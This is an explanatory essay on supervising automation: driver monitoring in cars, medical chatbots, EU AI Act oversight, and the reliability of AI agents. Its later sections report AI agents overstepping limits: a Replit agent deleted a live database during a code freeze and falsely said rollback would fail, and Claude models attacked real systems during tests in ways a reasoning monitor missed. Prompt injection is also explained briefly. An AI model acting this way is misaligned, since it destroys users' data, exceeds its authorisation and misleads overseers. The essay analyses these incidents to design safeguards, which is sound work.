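Carmakers sell two kinds of automation that can feel alike to the driver. With driver assistance (Level 2), the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The UN regulation on these systems keeps the driver responsible and requires constant monitoring. With Level 3 automation, the car drives itself under certain conditions and must give notice before it hands back control.

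NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two failures of Level 2 supervision. In one, on a February night in 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph on a San Antonio highway with Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, switched on hit a stationary car and killed its driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked.

In the last five seconds the driver looked at the car's central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. A camera monitored his eyes, but the software rated him as attentive. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and each glance at the road restarted the count. The NTSB estimated that he had been looking elsewhere for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

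A week later in Philadelphia, the driver of another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. The Mach-E driver was impaired and had probably been using her phone. NTSB investigators tested the same model and found that the software could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held above the steering wheel.

According to Shepardson, a news reporter, Ford noted that alcohol had impaired the driver in one of the crashes and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. Impairment does not explain the San Antonio crash, where police checked the Ford driver and found no sign of intoxication. Other drivers look away too. The NTSB cites several studies of real driving in which people used phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, with Level 2 automation than without it, so inattention is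 a foreseeable misuse.

For its top rating, Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, requires a better monitor that adds up glances, warns the driver after ten seconds of looking away within any 30, and resets the count only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. Such a monitor would probably have detected the San Antonio driver's inattention. But he had already received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and looked up only briefly, so another alert might not have saved anyone. A car that slowed down whenever its driver kept looking away would depend less on the driver's response.

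The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, although the NTSB asked for one in 2020 and again after these crashes.

### Cars that hand back control

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h. The car has to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movement within the last 30 seconds. When it needs to hand back control, it follows a set sequence:

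1. The car detects that it will soon have to stop driving itself, for example because its exit is near or the lane markings have disappeared. It tells the driver to take over and switches off any film or game on its own screens.
2. Within four seconds it makes the warning more insistent and adds vibration.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car may start to stop itself ten seconds after the first warning, at the earliest. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

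At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to take over, and needs another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at about 4 m/s². It therefore has to warn the driver at least 520 metres before a planned handover point such as an exit. The car must keep driving and braking for obstacles during those ten seconds, so a driver who is slow to respond does not cause a crash. After a severe failure, however, the car may start to stop at once.

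Stopping in a lane can also be dangerous, as when the San Antonio driver hit a stopped car. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control from an automated car. Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds, though many of the studies simulated urgent situations. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without urgency, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

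Drivers take longer to drive well again than to take back control. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. Under the UN regulation, the car can hand over once the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors, even if they cannot yet drive well. Ten seconds seems acceptable as a minimum because the car must stay safe if nobody responds, but it would be a poor estimate of how long a driver needs to recover fully.

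### A careful driver or an average one

The UN regulation requires an automated car to avoid crashes that a "competent and careful" human driver could have avoided. In one of its models, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, then 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, such models separate the crashes the car has to prevent from those it does not.

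At 60 km/h, the careful driver in the UN benchmark stops in about 42 metres, while the driver assumed in the US Green Book needs about 82. An automated car that needed 60 metres would stop sooner than the driver engineers design roads for, but it would still fail the UN benchmark. Road engineers assume a driver who takes longer to stop so that roads protect almost everyone, and regulators compare machines with a quicker driver so that a poor machine cannot pass.

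Regulators have kept this approach for cars without a human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require these cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The January draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, also described that driver as "careful".

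The average crash rate would be a much lower standard than the rate for careful drivers, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or on the phone. Suppose careful drivers do 95% of all driving and have one crash per million kilometres, while impaired or distracted drivers do the other 5% and have eleven. The average would then be 1.5 crashes per million kilometres, 50% higher than the rate for careful drivers.

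0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.5 crashes per million kilometres

A machine with a crash rate of 1.4 is safer than the average driver, but a careful driver with a rate of 1.0 who switches to it has 40% more crashes.

The case for the lower standard is that total crashes would still fall by about 7% if everyone switched to machines that met it. Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND argued in 2017 that allowing machines slightly better than the average driver would save more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. This is a real drawback of strict rules. But regulators cannot count on the most dangerous drivers switching first, and pedestrians cannot choose which machines they encounter.

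The careful-driver standard is also easier to test. A regulator can stage a sudden lane change on a track and see whether the car avoids the crash. To show that a machine matches the US average of about one death per 100 million miles, a company would need to log roughly 300 million miles without a death.

### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

A driver has to judge what the machine is doing, and someone who asks an AI for advice also has to describe the problem and understand the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios that doctors had written. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain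 the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
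| Chatbot, during its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with 56% for the chatbots alone and 20% for random guessing.

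Bean and colleagues think information got lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Many of them had the right answer on the screen and did not use it, which is almost the opposite of automation bias.

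The chatbots were partly at fault. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tested its product this way would be designing for an operator much more capable than its customers.

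The experiment ran in autumn 2024, and today's models are far better, but lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem even then. A newer chatbot would help most by asking about missing symptoms and ending with one clear recommendation. Companies can only find out whether their chatbot does this by testing it on ordinary people. The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 to take part. Real patients would try harder, but they would have no written summary of their symptoms to work from.

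### Professionals who use AI advice

Even experts do not reliably benefit from AI advice. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a chatbot diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and another in which AI did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the professionals who used it.

Professionals also follow wrong advice. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but this did not prevent the drop in scores. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show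 whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

People and AI can also work well together. In 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

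The difference in design probably matters. The doctors in Pakistan received a finished answer they could simply accept. The Swedish radiologists still read every scan, and the AI helped decide which ones should get a second look. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. Radiologists also read scans all day, so they get the practice that Bainbridge's operators lacked.

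### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU has made supervision of AI a legal requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the rule, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In particular, the people overseeing a system have to be able to:

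- understand its limits and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

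The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's requirement to remain aware of automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to print a notice. The organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as tiredness and workload, but the Act places the duty on the provider. A breach would also be hard to prove, because one wrong decision rarely shows that the person was biased, and in areas such as fair hiring people disagree about which decision was right. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, adds that people trust accurate systems more and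 so notice their failures less, which makes the most accurate systems the hardest to supervise.

Together, these criticisms imply that the article assumes an overseer who stays alert through thousands of correct outputs and still spots the wrong one. Mackworth's volunteers could not do this, and the doctors in Pakistan did not, although they knew more about AI than most.

Defenders can point to the word "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that compliance should depend on whether measures work, so a notice that changes nothing would not comply. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight can also work without catching every error immediately. A bank's overseer, unlike a driver, can review a month of loan decisions, see that one group of applicants fares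 badly, and stop the system.

This reply seems right if somebody measures how well the overseers do. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and mention testing each oversight arrangement as a possible but costly ideal. Airport security software already does something similar by sometimes adding a picture of a weapon to a bag's X-ray image and recording whether the screener notices. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports reduce this risk by telling screeners straight away that the weapon was not real, and an AI tool could likewise identify planted advice before anyone acted on it.

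## AI agents as fallible users of tools

Under the EU's rules, overseers check what an AI system produces. An AI agent also acts on its output, using software tools to take a series of steps towards a goal. This makes it an operator, like a pilot or a control-room worker, so its designers have to decide how often to expect errors from it and how its tools should handle them.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Its developers give an AI model descriptions of the available tools, such as one that looks up orders and one that pays money back, and of the information each tool needs. The model only writes text. When it writes a request in the right format, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then requests another tool or stops.

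### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If something catches and repairs 90% of the errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the agent completes the task about 95% of the time.

| Steps | Success with no repairs | Success with 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
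| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

These figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats as a useful baseline, not an established law. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or did scientific analysis. In the software runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong when the previous step was correct and 40.4% when it was wrong. In the computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

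Errors therefore come in clusters. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. If those errors fell at random, only a quarter of runs of the average length, 28 steps, would be error-free, but with clustering about 43% would be. An agent therefore has more error-free runs than its average error rate suggests, and more errors in the remaining runs.

Studies of how success falls with task length give mixed results. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one of the ten models tested solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula for a constant failure rate predicts 33%. But the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, above the roughly 34% predicted. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal tested older models on artificial tasks, so the success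 rates themselves are out of date.

The 90% repair rate is also an assumption. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of software runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test reveals an error the agent overlooked. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. At a repair rate of one in seven, the 50-step task would succeed 65% of the time, hardly better than with no repairs. The refund agent also lacks this feedback, because no test fails when it refunds the wrong order.

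### What performance to assume

Benchmark scores are usually average success rates on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

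If the errors had fallen at random, a model with 97% accuracy would have got all 16 answers to a question right only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes, which are the only ones where trying again helps.

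Error rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people's score of 90.8% on the original questions came after the researchers had removed those that more than one of four people got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, while people did best on pictures, so a designer cannot predict an agent's errors by imagining a person doing the task. But in 8% of wrong answers, a model made a more familiar mistake, solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise instead of reading the changed detail, much as the copilot of the Constellation used habits from the DC-4.

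For longer work, the evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that an agent can complete 50% or 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Designers of unattended systems would want a figure for 99%, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimating it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The page also explains that a 50% success rate can average very different rates on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can identify which of its tasks an agent reliably completes can delegate those.

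In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and also tested them with reworded instructions and failing tools. Most agents coped with the faulty tools, but many did worse when only the wording changed. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable as an unattended system.

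For an AI agent, the equivalent of a slow driver is a bad run on an awkwardly worded request. A designer can reasonably plan for an average run if someone will check the work or can easily undo it. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that the agent will at some point take the most harmful action its tools allow, just as British regulators do not count on reactor operators to act in the first half-hour after a fault. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before repeated tests begin, which makes it harder for a company to lower them after seeing the scores.

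### Guards on tools

Designers can build guards into the tools themselves. The refund agent could have five.

| Guard | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The tool can refund only the current customer's orders | The wrong order from the right customer |
| Arguments that cannot be malformed | The agent picks an order from a list, and the tool fills in the amount | A wrong choice from the list |
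| Informative error messages | "This order was refunded on 3 May" instead of "Error 54" | Errors the tool cannot detect |
| Previews | A member of staff sees the amount and recipient before payment | Errors that staff approve from habit |
| Reversible actions | The payment leaves after an hour, and staff can cancel it until then | Errors that nobody notices within the hour |

Agents often used to send requests that software could not read. In 21% of runs, Mittal's agents did so at least once. Developers can now prevent this by restricting what the model can write. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a new model followed complicated formats 93% of the time through training alone, and 100% of the time when software blocked any text that would break the format. A correctly formatted request can still contain a mistake, such as a refund to the wrong person.

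The classic experiment on rejecting faulty edits is *SWE-agent* (2024), in which an agent using GPT-4 Turbo tried to fix 300 software bugs. Its editing tool checked each change for syntax errors, rejected faulty changes and explained what was wrong. The agent fixed 18.0% of the bugs with this tool, 15.0% with the same tool but no check, and 10.3% with no special editing tool. The check added only nine fixed bugs, which could be partly chance, while the whole tool added 23. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit, so it helps to make the first edit easy to get right. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), the main agent hands edits to a smaller model that specialises in editing, instead of writing them itself in a strict format.

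Guards of this kind mostly catch the effects of earlier problems. Rahman and colleagues found that faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, made up 45% of all errors, but only about a third of those were new errors, and the rest followed from something that had gone wrong earlier. Reasoning errors were much more often the origin. In human-factors terms, many of the bad commands followed a mistake, meaning a wrong plan, which a format check cannot repair.

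Checking whole runs can help with wrong plans. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find errors and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. This works when an agent can try a task several times in a copy of the system, but not when each attempt has real effects, such as sending a customer a refund.

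The same researchers found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, which the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large folder that held the only copy of weeks of results. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which is a good reason to limit what an agent can reach instead of listing what it must not do.

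### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody could change the live system, but the agent deleted the live database. According to SFist (2025), it also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The freeze and the instruction were just text, so they worked only if the agent followed them every time. No barrier separated the live database from a copy for the agent to work on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. Fortune (2025) reports that the company then separated the two databases automatically, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

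The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Fortune reports that he did it by hand, while the software engineer Vanlightly says he used the rollback. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback as covering "any database changes". People who have to repair an agent's error therefore need information about recovery that does not come from the agent.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible, human-sounding explanation whether or not it is true. Separate databases would have protected the live data whether the cause was a slip, a mistake or a violation.

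### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an analysis of four incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests built by an outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents. A simpler safeguard was also missing, since none of the instructions specified which systems belonged to the exercise.

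Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned badly, by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task despite the risk of harm. In a simulation of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that its actions were unauthorised. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped, but a 30% rate is far too high to rely on a model's judgement instead of isolation.

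Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. A separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. THERP's analysts would call this dependence, since the checker relied on the operator's account.

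These are the company's own findings, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. Isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access. Such a test needs limits on what the agent can do online.

### What carries over from human operators

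Agents are much easier to test than people. Confirming a very low error rate takes roughly 3,000 attempts, which is impractical with reactor crews. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model, and says these should in theory take about a day. But repeating the same task 3,000 times gives little evidence about other tasks. The result also applies only to the version tested, and updating the model changes all of a company's agents at once.

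An agent can get worse as it works, even though it does not get tired or bored like the volunteers who watched Mackworth's dial. In Mittal's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, probably in part because early errors led to later ones.

METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which leaves a supervisor less time to step in. If an agent deletes a record every five seconds and a person takes five minutes to notice, it will have deleted 60 records by then. Amazon slowed down its server-removal tool after the S3 outage, and slowing down an agent's deletions limits the damage in the same way.

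People can be fooled by what they read, as the officer in Hawaii may have been by the drill recording. Agents are more vulnerable to this because the user's instructions and the material the agent is working on both reach the model as text. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Training a model to resist these attacks helps, but narrow permissions limit the damage when an attack succeeds. An agent that reads strangers' emails should not also be able to send money without approval.

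### Checkers that share faults

Companies often ask one AI model to check another. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If half the errors that one misses also get past the other, about 5% get past both, so the second checker halves the number of missed errors instead of cutting it tenfold. THERP's formula for "high dependence" gives a similar figure, 5.5%.

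Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

Chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If an agent and its checker each have a 10% error rate, the probability that both err is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A joint error rate of 5% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. On one measure, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, which would give joint error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing a checker from another company helps a little, but a more accurate checker usually helps more.

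Larger panels of models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. People also disagreed on many of the items, so "wrong" sometimes means only that a model differed from the majority of 100 people. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors.

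People also make the same mistakes as one another. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that programs written separately by 27 programmers failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Across a million test inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance, often on hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still reduced failures, with a single program failing 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failing 131 times.

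Copies of a single model are likely to share even more faults than different models do, and a company may run thousands of them. If an update makes the refund agent misread dates, every copy will misread them on the same day. Releasing updates in stages limits this problem, as it does for other software. Individual actions are better checked by something other than another model. For example, a payment system that rejects any refund larger than the original order will block such refunds no matter how many agents have approved them.
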